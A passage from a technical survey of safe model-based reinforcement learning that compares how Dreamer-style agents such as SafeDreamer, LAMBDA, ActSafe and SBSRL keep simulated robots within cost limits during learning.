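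Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, address hidden hazards by giving DreamerV3 extra information during training. A simulator knows where every obstacle is, even if the robot's camera doesn't show it. PIGDreamer trains two world models side by side, one on camera images and one on this *privileged information*. It uses the privileged information in three places:

- The latent state from the camera learns to match a richer one that also draws on the simulator's data.
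- The reward and cost predictors learn with access to privileged information.
- So do the two critics, which estimate future reward and future cost.

The actor uses only the camera's latent state, and the privileged parts are switched off after training. During imagination, the two models run in sync for 15 steps so the critics can evaluate each imagined situation using information the actor lacks.

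Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem, from which they conclude that agents without privileged information underestimate risk. The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem compares optimal values, which are maximums over actions, and the maximum cost is that of an agent trying to collide. Suppose an obstacle is hidden on the left or on the right with equal probability. An agent that knew the side could hit it every time, while one that didn't could hit it only half the time. The "underestimate" is the difference between 1 and 0.5. But a robot that always drives left will hit the obstacle half the time whatever information its critic has, so 0.5 is the correct average for it.

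This average is the same in both situations. It is too low when the obstacle is on the left and too high when it's on the right, so the robot can't learn to slow down only when it needs to. Privileged information helps if earlier observations contain some clue to the difference, because the latent state can learn to keep that clue. Without a clue, the actor still can't distinguish the two situations, and its best policy is to be careful in both.

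The experimental evidence for PIGDreamer is better. On five simulated navigation tasks with a small camera image, it came close to zero cost and earned more reward than the other methods, including SafeDreamer, a version of Dreamer with a cost limit. On three of the tasks, the average cost was between 0.43 and 0.83 per episode of 1,000 steps. Most of the benefit came from the improved latent state. Without it, the agent did only slightly better than with no privileged information. Training took 28 per cent longer than for SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues note that the extra information didn't help on every task, and they tested only in simulation. A robot learning in a real room would need additional sensors installed to supply the privileged information.

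### The dilemma of learning from accidents

Real interaction corrects many of these errors. If the model wrongly predicts a clear path, the policy tries it, the robot hits the vase, and the next version of the model is trained on the collision. Exploitation makes this efficient because the policy goes straight to the places where the model is too optimistic, which are also where accidents happen. An accident in a simulator is useful training data, but on a real robot the damage may happen before the model is corrected.

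An agent left to itself tends to discover its model's optimistic errors by having accidents. Pessimistic errors are harmless, but the agent may never discover them. If the model wrongly predicts that a safe detour is dangerous, the policy avoids the detour and never collects the data that would correct the model.

Training a world model on more failures doesn't necessarily make it better at telling good actions from bad ones. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) added new failures of a robot policy to the training data. The model's optimism fell by 12.4 percentage points, but it also gave lower values to actions that succeeded. Such a model could lead a policy to favor standing still.

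The logged data must also be accurate. If a person or a safety system replaces the robot's dangerous command with a harmless one, and the buffer stores the original command next to the harmless result, the model learns that the dangerous command is safe. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish between the action a policy proposes and the one the robot carries out. An attacker can also poison the collected data so that the model learns to make false predictions.

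Learning from fewer real steps reduces the total number of accidents, but doesn't necessarily make each step safer. Shmueli and Shperberg added up the safety cost during training for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. Their imagination-based agent accumulated about 23,000 units in 1 million steps, while a model-free method accumulated 93,000 in 10 million and ended with a weaker policy. Over the first million steps, however, the model-free method incurred less cost, because the imagination-based agent learned to run sooner and so started breaking the speed limit earlier.

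Some errors can be corrected without real accidents. The repair in *A Case of Mistaken Identity* used simulated examples of how different actions play out from the same starting point, and it improved the policy on the real robot. This works for mistakes that a simulator can reproduce, such as a failed grasp, but not for errors about things that nobody thought to simulate.

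## Putting a cost limit on imagined behaviour

Safe versions of Dreamer add two networks to make the actor avoid the harm that the world model predicts. The *cost predictor* predicts the cost of each imagined step, and the *cost critic* estimates the cost that the current actor will go on to incur. The agent combines their outputs into a lambda-return for cost, using the same formula as for reward. Each imagined state now has estimates of future reward and future cost, which the agent needs a way to weigh against each other.

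### A penalty that sets its own size

The usual way to solve a constrained Markov decision process is to turn the limit into a penalty of variable size:

max over policies, min over p ≥ 0: return − p × (cost − limit)

The number p is a *Lagrange multiplier*. The literature writes it as λ, but that letter already appears in the lambda-return. It plays the same role as the fixed penalty per collision in the vase example, except that training adjusts it. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below, but never drops below zero.

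In that example, the direct route earned 10 points with two collisions and the detour earned 6 with none, so the robot preferred the detour only if p was above 2. Suppose the limit is 0.5 collisions, p starts at 0, and each update adds half of the excess cost to p. On the direct route the excess is 1.5, so p rises to 0.75, 1.5 and then 2.25, when the detour scores higher. If someone doubles the points per trip, p keeps rising until it passes 4, and the designer doesn't have to work out either threshold. But once the robot takes the detour, its cost is below the limit, so p falls and the robot may go back to the direct route. Refinements of the method mostly try to damp these swings.

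### LAMBDA: the worst of five models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applies the multiplier to a Dreamer agent. The agent, LAMBDA, builds on DreamerV1 and trains its actor with gradients through the dynamics. Because the data don't determine a single correct world model, LAMBDA keeps track of the weights that the model passes through during training, fits a normal distribution to them, and draws five sets of weights from that distribution. This takes less memory and computation than training several separate models.

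The same actor then runs in all five models from the same starting state. LAMBDA uses the highest of the five return estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates. Suppose the models predict costs of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30 against a limit of 25. The average, 18.8, is under the limit, but LAMBDA uses 30, so the penalty rises. The optimistic return estimate encourages the agent to try promising behaviour, while the pessimistic cost estimate discourages behaviour that even one model predicts will be harmful. In tests by As and colleagues, an agent that used the average over the five models was less safe, got lower returns, and failed to learn one of the six tasks. Using the highest cost estimate can't help when all five models miss the same hazard.

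For the penalty, LAMBDA uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared term. Let Δ be the cost minus the limit:

If p + μΔ ≥ 0: penalty = pΔ + (μ/2)Δ², and the new p = p + μΔ

Otherwise: penalty = −p²/(2μ), and the new p = 0

The coefficient μ controls how strongly the penalty reacts, and it never decreases during training. Take p = 0.5 and μ = 1, and suppose the cost is 5 over the limit, then 3 under it twice:

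| Update | Δ | p before | Penalty | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 12.5 = 15 | 5.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 5.5 | 5.5 × (−3) + 4.5 = −12 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 2.5 | −6.25 / 2 = −3.125 | 0 |

The slope of the penalty with respect to cost equals the new multiplier, so in the first update the actor gains 5.5 points of return for each unit of cost it avoids, although the old multiplier was only 0.5. The squared term makes the slope rise immediately when the violation is large. In the second update, the actor still gains 2.5 points per unit of cost avoided, although it is already below the limit. In the third, it gains nothing by avoiding cost and optimises only for reward.

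Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with camera images, a cost limit of 25 per episode, and 1 or 2 million training steps. It was the only agent tested that stayed within the limit on all six, with average costs between 9.1 and 23.1. Its reward averaged about 1.5 times that of unconstrained PPO, but this depends on one task with a four-legged robot, where it scored 5.4 times as much. Without that task, LAMBDA averages 0.75 times PPO's reward, compared with 0.98 times for the model-free Constrained Policy Optimization, which exceeded the cost limit on every task.

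LAMBDA barely learned to push a box to a goal, because the box hid the goal from the camera. When the researchers made the box partly transparent, the agent solved the task safely.

### Safe SLAC: real costs for the multiplier

LAMBDA adjusts its multiplier using imagined costs, whereas Safe SLAC, the agent introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022), uses real ones. Safe SLAC is not a Dreamer agent. Its world model learns to predict images, rewards and costs, but the agent uses it only to provide a latent state. The actor and the two critics learn from replayed real experience, not imagined rollouts.

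Hogewind and colleagues first adjusted the multiplier using the cost critic's estimates. These were so biased that the agent couldn't learn safe policies, so the researchers switched to the total cost of each real training episode.

Whether the multiplier is updated from imagined or real costs matters for Dreamer agents because their imagined costs can be too low, as in Shmueli and Shperberg's simulated battle. If the imagined cost is below the limit but the real cost is above it, updates from imagined costs would lower the multiplier when updates from real costs would raise it. LAMBDA's pessimism offsets some of this error. Using real costs avoids it, but the agent has to incur each cost before it can be used.

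Safe SLAC met the cost limit of 25 on five of the six tasks. With the four-legged robot it went slightly over, and tripling the multiplier's learning rate reduced the cost substantially but also lowered the reward. On a task with many obstacles, Safe SLAC needed about 40 per cent more steps to match LAMBDA's reward, but then kept improving, partly because it used more of the permitted cost. It also trained faster, taking 10 hours 14 minutes per million steps on one task, compared with 13 hours 20 minutes for LAMBDA.

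### SafeDreamer's three variants

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3 and aimed for almost no cost at all. They built three variants:

| Variant | How the agent chooses actions | What sets the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP (online safety-reward planning) | Plans at every step | No multiplier |
| OSRP-Lag | Plans at every step | Cost of real episodes |
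| BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) | Uses an actor trained in imagination | Imagined cost |

"Online" in these names means that the agent plans while it acts. All three variants collect data through online interaction.

**OSRP** uses the world model much as PlaNet does, but its planner, the *constrained cross-entropy method*, also checks cost. At each step it works as follows:

1. The planner starts with a normal distribution over sequences of 15 actions.
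2. It samples 500 sequences and runs each one through the world model.
3. For each plan, it estimates the return with the reward critic's help. It also adds up the predicted costs and scales the total to the length of a whole episode.
4. It counts the plans whose scaled cost is below the limit. If there are enough of them, it discards the others and ranks the safe plans by return. If there are too few, it ranks *all* the plans by cost, lowest first, and ignores return.
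5. It fits a new distribution to the best plans and repeats the process, for six rounds in total.
6. It samples a plan from the final distribution, carries out the first action and starts again.

For example, suppose the planner requires 50 safe plans. If only 20 of the 500 pass, it keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost, including some above the limit if it keeps more than 20. The next round samples around these plans, which should produce more safe ones. Once 80 pass, the planner can look for the most rewarding of them.

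The scaling makes the check strict. For a 1,000-step episode, a predicted cost of 1 over a 15-step plan scales to about 67. With a limit of 2, a plan passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03, equivalent to a 3 per cent chance of one unsafe step.

This is still not a guarantee. If no plan passes, the robot acts on a low-cost one anyway, and the planner never checks the plan it finally samples. Planning is also slow, because each decision requires 45,000 predictions (six rounds of 500 plans with 15 steps each).

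When enough plans are safe, **OSRP-Lag** changes the ranking by subtracting p times the estimated future cost from each plan's return. This estimate includes the cost critic's value, so a plan that ends just in front of the vase, heading towards it at speed, can be ranked lower even if it has no predicted cost within 15 steps.

The multiplier comes from a PID controller, a feedback rule common in engineering. It responds to how far the last episode's cost exceeded the limit, the running total of that excess, and any increase in cost since the episode before. In the published settings, p can't exceed 0.1, and a single episode that exceeds the limit by one unit is enough to raise it to that maximum.

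**BSRP-Lag** does no planning when it acts. Like DreamerV3, it trains an actor on 15-step imagined rollouts, but with a different aim:

maximise return + η × entropy − penalty

BSRP-Lag trains its actor with DreamerV3's return and entropy terms and LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian penalty, which it applies to the lambda-return for cost. Once trained, the actor can choose an action immediately, which suits robots that have to react fast. Unlike LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag has only one world model, so no pessimistic estimate offsets the costs that the model fails to predict.

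### The tests in Safety-Gymnasium

Huang and colleagues tested the variants in Safety-Gymnasium, a maintained successor to Safety Gym that includes all the original tasks. Depending on the task, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals, pushes a box to them, or presses a series of buttons. It incurs a cost when it enters a marked danger zone, touches a pillar, touches or moves a vase, or touches a moving obstacle called a "gremlin". Higher levels of a task have more obstacles.

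The robot starts each episode in a safe place, so it could always achieve zero cost by standing still. A low cost therefore means little without a good reward.

The main experiment covered five tasks, using small camera images from the front and back of the robot. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, with five runs per experiment and a cost limit of 2 per episode. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3 per cent less cost. On two tasks, driving to goals among a few obstacles and pushing a box, SafeDreamer matched the reward of the unconstrained DreamerV3 with almost no cost.

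Some of the gap between SafeDreamer and LAMBDA may come from something other than how SafeDreamer handles cost. SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a stronger agent than DreamerV1. Huang and colleagues also lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2 but kept its original multiplier settings, although As and colleagues recommend tuning these for new tasks. Still, the finished SafeDreamer policies committed almost no violations, which no earlier agent had achieved on this benchmark from images alone.

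No variant was best everywhere:

- Among moving gremlins, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, probably because it could plan around the obstacles as they moved.
- In the box-pushing task, the best technique is to wedge the front of the robot into a gap in the box and drive forward. BSRP-Lag discovered this, but both planning variants had trouble finding it among a limited number of short plans.
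- On the task with the most obstacles, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP, because its cost critic also counted risks beyond the end of the plan.

Huang and colleagues also tried planning with the real simulator instead of a learned model, without any critics. This planner still had trouble staying safe among the gremlins. The researchers attribute this to the missing cost critic, but OSRP chooses its plans without one too. The simulator-based planner also compared only 150 plans per round instead of 500, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

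Three driving simulators gave similar results for BSRP-Lag:

| Simulator | What counts as cost | Agent | Performance | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | Skidding wheels | DreamerV3 | Reward 775 | 580 |
| | | BSRP-Lag | Reward 763 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | Hitting barriers or fences | DreamerV3 | Reward 32.2 | 56.4 |
| | | BSRP-Lag | Reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| MetaDrive | Crashing or leaving the road | PPO with a modified reward | Arrived in 72% of tests | 14.1 |
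| | | BSRP-Lag | Arrived in 100% of tests | 2.2 |

In Car-Racing, the agent stopped skidding and gave up less than 2 per cent of the reward for safety. In FormulaOne, it gave up 21 per cent. In MetaDrive, the car learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense and drive on when it thinned. That result comes from only ten test drives on the road where the agent had trained, though the other vehicles started in different places each time.

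### What the low cost depends on

The limit had to be above zero because the cost predictor and the cost critic usually output a small positive number even in a completely safe situation. With a limit of zero, the planner might reject every plan. BSRP-Lag could work with a limit of zero on some tasks, but it needed more data. Lower limits generally brought the cost closer to zero and tended to reduce the reward.

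Wang and colleagues classify SafeDreamer as a defence at the stage where an agent evaluates and compares imagined futures. It can therefore act only on hazards that are still represented after the earlier stages, and the ablations by Huang and colleagues support this. When they removed the reconstruction loss, the reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall at all. The cost fell more when the random part *z* of the latent state was larger. Both results suggest that the cost predictor works well only if the latent state contains enough detail about the scene.

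The predictor also needs enough examples of harm. As the agent becomes safer, unsafe steps make up a smaller share of the replay buffer, and a predictor that always outputs "safe" is right more often. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the predictor's loss helped reduce the cost, and LAMBDA also uses this weighting.

In two further tests, which used sensor readings instead of images, SafeDreamer calculated the cost directly from its reconstruction of the readings, without the cost predictor. This is only possible if the designer can write down the rule for cost, such as a minimum distance to every obstacle. Such a rule is much easier to write for distance readings than for camera images.

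### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that a fixed cost limit for plans is hard to choose. They also retested SafeDreamer on sensor readings and got less favourable results. Their agent, SPOWL, uses the same augmented Lagrangian with a world model based on TD-MPC2.

If the planner includes the cost critic's estimates, nearly every plan appears to exceed the cost limit early in training, because the critic predicts the future costs of a policy that is still unsafe. The reward starts to rise only once these estimates fall below the limit. If the planner leaves the critic out, it counts costs only over the next three steps, and a limit that seems strict can permit a lot of harm. For example, with a limit of one violation per three-step plan, a 200-step episode could still contain about 70 violations.

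SPOWL therefore compares plans with its current policy instead of applying a fixed cost limit. It samples plans from the policy, averages their predicted return and cost, and looks for plans that are at least as good on both. If it finds none, it uses the policy's own plans. After 5 million steps on seven tasks, its average cost was between 0.3 and 5.4 per episode. However, because plans only have to be as good as the policy's, a dangerous plan can pass while the policy itself is still dangerous.

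Latyshev and colleagues also tested reconstruction, and their result differs from SafeDreamer's. Adding a decoder to SPOWL made it no safer and reduced its reward, probably because SPOWL receives distances to obstacles directly and doesn't have to find them in an image.

PIGDreamer also uses the augmented Lagrangian, and gives the critics extra information from a simulator during training. Dongchi Huang and colleagues compared it with other ways of using such information on a second benchmark, Guard, where it performed 136 per cent better than the alternatives. Two of the alternatives had beaten SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium but did worse than it on Guard, so the extra information can also hurt performance.

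*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) regards SafeDreamer as the best method on short Safety Gym tasks but argues that single-policy methods fail on long ones. Its agent, ITES, uses two policies. One sets a nearby subgoal that a cost model rates as safe, and the other tries to reach it.

To train the second policy, ITES imagines that policy's path to the subgoal and checks how safe the state is at one randomly chosen step. Adding up the cost over the whole path instead made the gradients explode, especially over 10 to 20 steps, and the agent ended up less safe. A single random check avoids this problem and still gives a correct estimate of the path's safety on average. ITES stayed within its limit in every training run on long navigation and manipulation tasks that earlier methods failed to solve.

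A multiplier can also work without a world model. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast testing of safe agents, PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free agent with a multiplier, was the only standard method to satisfy every cost limit on the two harder levels. But the easiest level alone used 500 million training steps, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a robot. SafeDreamer used 2 million steps on different tasks, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of how many steps the world model saves.

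### Real hazards before the policy is safe

SafeDreamer reports near-zero cost for its final policy, but the agent first fills its replay buffer with random actions. Safe SLAC starts with 60,000 random steps and ITES with 30,000.

LAMBDA's results show that a finished policy can have a much lower cost than the agent had during training. Averaged over the six tasks, its finished policies had a cost of 16.3 per episode, below the limit of 25. During training, the average was 0.036 per step, or 36 per 1,000-step episode, which is above the limit. When training cost rates are measured relative to an unconstrained agent's, LAMBDA's was also slightly worse than those of two model-free agents with multipliers.

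*SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training language-guided robots in a world model, classifies Lagrangian methods as not "anticipatory", meaning that they don't prevent violations before they happen in the real world. The label fits the model-free methods the paper lists and OSRP-Lag's multiplier, which responds to real episodes. It fits BSRP-Lag less clearly, because BSRP-Lag's actor can learn to avoid a collision that has happened only in imagination, but only after the cost predictor has learned from similar real collisions.

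Huang and colleagues say that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the start of training, and its cost falls early in many of their experiments. However, the multiplier does not enforce this, because it only discourages violations in later updates and never blocks an action. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL, too, can violate its constraints early in training, whereas *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports meeting the constraint throughout learning on real hardware.

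Yarden As and colleagues suggest giving the agent the rule for assigning costs in advance, so that it could learn from imagined violations without ever committing a real one. A robot that already knows that touching a vase incurs a cost wouldn't have to break one to find out. It would still have to learn how far it slides when it brakes, and until then it could imagine stopping in time but hit the vase anyway.

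## Exploring only where the model is sure enough

An agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier can still collect data with a policy that exceeds the cost limit. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, so the agent has to use a still-incomplete world model to judge each policy before running it.

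*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proposed an algorithm that judges where the agent can explore using epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. When the agent decides which policies to allow, it treats uncertainty about a policy's effects as a reason against it. Among the allowed policies, it favours those with the most uncertain effects, because running them will add the most to what the model covers.

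### How ActSafe picks a policy

In each episode, ActSafe goes through four steps:

1. It keeps every model of the environment that fits the data so far.
2. It allows a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit even in the worst of these models. The allowed policies form the *safe set*.
3. From the safe set, it runs the policy that should pass through the most uncertain states.
4. The new data rule out some models. Worst-case costs fall, and more policies enter the safe set.

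To do this, the agent needs a model that outputs two things for each state s and action a: a mean prediction μ(s, a) of the next state, and an uncertainty σ(s, a). A candidate model f is plausible if, for every state and action,

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

where β sets the width of the band. Write J(π, f) for the expected cost of an episode under policy π in model f, and d for the cost limit. Then

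safe set: all π for which the maximum of J(π, f) over plausible f is at most d

next policy: the π in the safe set with the largest E[Σ σ(sₜ, aₜ)]

ActSafe does not use the task's reward during this *expansion* stage, which lasts a fixed number of episodes. It then maximises reward while staying within the safe set.

### Why seeking reward can leave a robot stuck

Suppose the robot with the vase has a limit of 0.5 collisions per episode and can choose between three routes. Part of the floor has wet tiles, and the robot has never driven on them. (The numbers are invented.)

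| Route | Points per episode | Worst-case collisions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wide detour on dry floor | 6 | 0.1 |
| Loop over the wet tiles, far from the vase | 4 | 0.3 |
| Short route over the wet tiles, past the vase | 9 | 1.6 |

The short route is in fact safe, with 0.1 collisions on average, but in some plausible models the robot slides into the vase. A robot that seeks reward within the safe set therefore takes the detour every time. Because it never touches the tiles, the worst-case estimate for the short route stays at 1.6 collisions, and the robot keeps earning 6 points.

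ActSafe sends the robot round the loop, where it can slide without hitting anything. If the worst case for the short route falls to 0.9 after one loop and to 0.4 after two, the short route enters the safe set. The robot scores four points fewer over the two loops than it would have on the detour, and it makes up the difference within two episodes.

Optimism about reward, which LAMBDA uses, wouldn't help here. Even under the most favourable model, the loop earns about 4 points, so the robot would still choose the detour. The loop is worth driving only because the robot would learn about another route from it.

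### What the theorem guarantees

As and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ:

- The expected cost is within the limit in every episode.
- After a finite number of episodes, the agent has a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the *reachable* safe set.

The safety proof assumes that the true environment is among the plausible models. A policy's worst-case cost across those models then can't be lower than its true cost, so a policy that meets the cost limit in the worst case also meets it in reality. Near-optimality follows because each expansion episode visits the most uncertain states available. The worst-case costs therefore approach the true ones, and policies that really are safe come to meet the limit in the worst case too.

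"Reachable" is an important restriction. A robot might be able to stop before a gap in the floor if it drives slowly, and clear it if it drives very fast, but fall in at every speed between. An agent that extends its safe set by small increases in speed won't get to the fast crossing, so the theorem doesn't cover that crossing.

The theorem is also of little use for estimating how long learning takes, because its bound on the number of episodes grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps in an episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, T⁶ is 10¹⁸.

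The formal safe set would grow very slowly too. The theorem adds a new policy when it is close enough to one already in the set. With 1,000 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and a cost limit of 25, the difference between the two policies' actions may shift the next state by at most 0.000025 standard deviations of the noise per step, on average. As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is difficult to implement. Their working version checks each policy's worst-case cost directly, as in the four steps above.

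### Where the assumptions may fail

The theorem assumes that the dynamics and the cost are smooth, meaning that a small change in state or action changes the outcome by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Contact often violates this assumption, since a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the vase tips over. Safety Gym, the benchmark for most of the ActSafe experiments, violates it by design, because its cost jumps from 0 to 1 when the robot touches something. The designer also has to know in advance a numerical bound on how irregular the dynamics can be.

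The agent must start with at least one safe policy. This assumption is crucial, according to As and colleagues, because no policy can be shown to be safe without any prior knowledge. They suggest getting the first policies from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

The hardest condition to check is *calibration*, which means that the true environment lies within the band around the model's predictions. For a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty follows from an exact formula, calibration can be proved if the other assumptions hold. But Gaussian processes become too slow with large datasets, so camera-based agents use ensembles of neural networks instead. These agents usually measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, and there is no proof that this measure is calibrated.

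In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement between networks as a measure of uncertainty in the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) that Dreamer uses. They trained five networks to predict the next latent state and ran 50-step imagined rollouts on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement measured the uncertainty of a single step well but could be misleading over long rollouts. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar ones, where the networks agreed even though their predictions were by then far from what the simulator would have done. If the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return.

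An agent like ActSafe could underestimate cost in the same way. If most of its data show ordinary driving, an imagined skid might turn back into ordinary driving after a few steps, with low predicted cost and little disagreement. Berger and colleagues didn't test cost predictions, and describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative. Their rollouts were more than three times as long as DreamerV3's, so the problem may be smaller in practice.

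Disagreement can also fail to signal prediction errors when the environment changes after training. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) studied a simulated block-pushing task, using a world model that is not a Dreamer model and predicts the output of a fixed image encoder. When the floor was made slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

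Khan and Šiljak trace the problem to the networks having learned to use the pusher's own speed but not the block's response to earlier pushes, which is where a slippery floor would show. Adding more networks probably wouldn't help, because all of them failed to use the same evidence. The gap between the predicted and actual next image did grow to 2.08 times its usual size, but a robot can measure that only after it has acted.

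### The version for camera images

ActSafe's practical version trains an ensemble of RSSMs. At each imagined step, each one predicts the next latent state, and the standard deviation of their predictions is used as σ. The agent picks one of the predictions at random and continues the imagined trajectory from it.

It doesn't search for the worst model. Instead, it adds a penalty for disagreement to every predicted cost:

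pessimistic cost = c(s, a) + λ σ(s, a)

For example, suppose the predicted cost is 0.01 per step, the disagreement is 0.04 and λ is 0.5. The pessimistic cost is then 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03 per step, or 30 over 1,000 steps. The policy therefore fails a limit of 25, although its predicted cost alone would total only 10. With a large enough λ, the pessimistic cost is an upper bound on the true cost, but As and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune.

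To keep the policy within the limit during training, they use a *log barrier*. In its basic form, the agent maximises

return + η ln(d − C)

where C is the pessimistic cost of an episode and η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls ever more steeply as C approaches d. With d = 25 and η = 1, one unit less cost is worth about 0.05 points of return when C is 5, 0.2 when C is 20, and 0.7 when C is 24. A Lagrange multiplier rises only once the cost has passed the limit, whereas the barrier pushes back before that. It can't start from an unsafe policy, however, because the logarithm doesn't exist when C is above d.

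The optimiser is guaranteed to keep every update within the limit, but only if the estimates of return, cost and their gradients are correct on average. As and colleagues say they can't formally meet this condition. Still, the barrier made a clear difference in their tests. When they replaced it with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, the agent broke the limit during learning, even though it began with the same data. The barrier lowered the reward slightly.

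### What ActSafe achieved

The tests closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two classic problems, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The pendulum had a speed limit, and the cart had to stay near the middle of its track. ActSafe explored for ten episodes and stayed within the limits in both tasks. A version that used only the mean prediction, without the uncertainty, was unsafe, as was OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety constraint. Both reached a higher final reward than ActSafe.

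For camera-based control, As and colleagues tested ActSafe in Safety Gym with a safety limit of 25 per episode and 5 million training steps. ActSafe broke the limit far less than LAMBDA, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag or the model-free Constrained Policy Optimization, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. With the four-legged Doggo robot, it again stayed safe but lost somewhat more reward. No agent managed to push a box with Doggo, so the published comparison leaves that task out.

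In other experiments, the robot earned a reward only at or near its goal, without the hints that normally guide it there. ActSafe did much better than a version that only sought reward, and it broke the safety limit once, on one of the three tasks. This result fits the argument for expanding the safe set but doesn't prove it, because an agent that only seeks reward also struggles with rare rewards when there is no safety limit.

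Safety limits can speed up exploration. ActSafe learned enough from 1 million exploration steps to solve a cart-pole task with rare rewards. OPAX, which could explore everywhere, failed after 1 million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe had a much smaller region to explore, so it came across the rewarding states sooner.

All the ActSafe experiments were simulations. In the most realistic one, a humanoid robot had to walk through a field of poles without hitting them. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX but still had some. It also started with a ready-made walking controller.

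### SafeDreamer retested

In these camera-based tests, BSRP-Lag generally did worse than ActSafe and LAMBDA on both reward and safety. That contradicts SafeDreamer's results, in which BSRP-Lag matched LAMBDA's reward with a far lower safety cost.

The world model can't explain the difference, since BSRP-Lag used the newer RSSM from DreamerV3 while ActSafe and LAMBDA used an older one. But the limit had changed from 2 to 25, and As and colleagues gave all the agents the same number of updates per real step, which may have suited BSRP-Lag less well than its original settings. They didn't test which change mattered.

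Latyshev and colleagues retested SafeDreamer on sensor readings and got a third result. Its violations were very low, but so was its reward, and it didn't learn at all on two harder tasks, with Doggo and with an ant-like robot. The ant could fail within a few steps, and SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps to collect data. SafeDreamer's near-zero violations therefore seem repeatable in some set-ups, but its balance of violations and reward depends heavily on the task and the settings.

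### The warm-up

ActSafe's safety results on camera-based tasks exclude the first 200,000 steps, when the agent collects data to calibrate its world model and nothing enforces the cost limit. As and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that no method can ensure safety with a randomly initialised network, and that the warm-up represents data collected under supervision in a controlled setting. All the agents compared had the same warm-up.

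The 200,000 steps before the safety constraint came into force make up only 4 per cent of the 5 million steps, but on a physical robot they could not be collected quickly. They would take nearly three hours at the pace of the quadruped in *DayDreamer*, which learned to walk in an hour.

A simulator could replace the warm-up. Yarden As and colleagues trained ActSafe for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then moved it to another with different motor gearing and floor damping to imitate the move to a real robot. The full agent transferred safely, but without the log barrier and the penalty for disagreement, it didn't always. How much pessimism the agent needs depends on how much the simulator differs from reality, and too much can reduce the reward.

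Recorded data from the real robot could also work, if there is already a safe way to control the robot. Two methods from 2026 use these substitutes, and both were tested on a real car.

### Testing each policy in several sampled models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a weakness of ActSafe: finding the worst plausible model is too hard, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty that the theorem doesn't cover. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a fixed number of complete models at random and requires the policy to be safe in every one of them:

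J(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model fᵐ

As data arrive, the algorithm trims any part of a sampled model that falls outside the plausible band. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between the true environment and the closest sample.

The guarantee depends on at least one sample being close to the truth. If a single random model has probability p of being close enough, the number of samples M needed to find one with probability 1 − δ is

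M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With δ = 5 per cent and p = 1 per cent, M is 299. But p shrinks exponentially with the number of values in the state. If the chance is 10 per cent for each value, a state of four values, such as the positions and speeds of a cart and its pole, has p = 0.01 per cent and needs about 30,000 samples. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples. Vignola and colleagues say the formula is conservative and far fewer samples are enough in practice. Their results support this, but it doesn't follow from their theorem.

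SBSRL also explores differently. It seeks reward from the start, but requires each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. In the example with the wet tiles, the detour would fail this requirement, so the robot would have to take the loop. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the requirement changes nothing. Once no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn within the safe set, and exploration stops. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes and that the final policy is close to the best one in a connected part of the safe set.

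On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that used only the mean prediction exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, which does not use reward in its first few episodes. These main experiments drew a new random prediction at every step instead of using complete sampled models, which the theorem doesn't cover, but versions with complete models performed about equally well.

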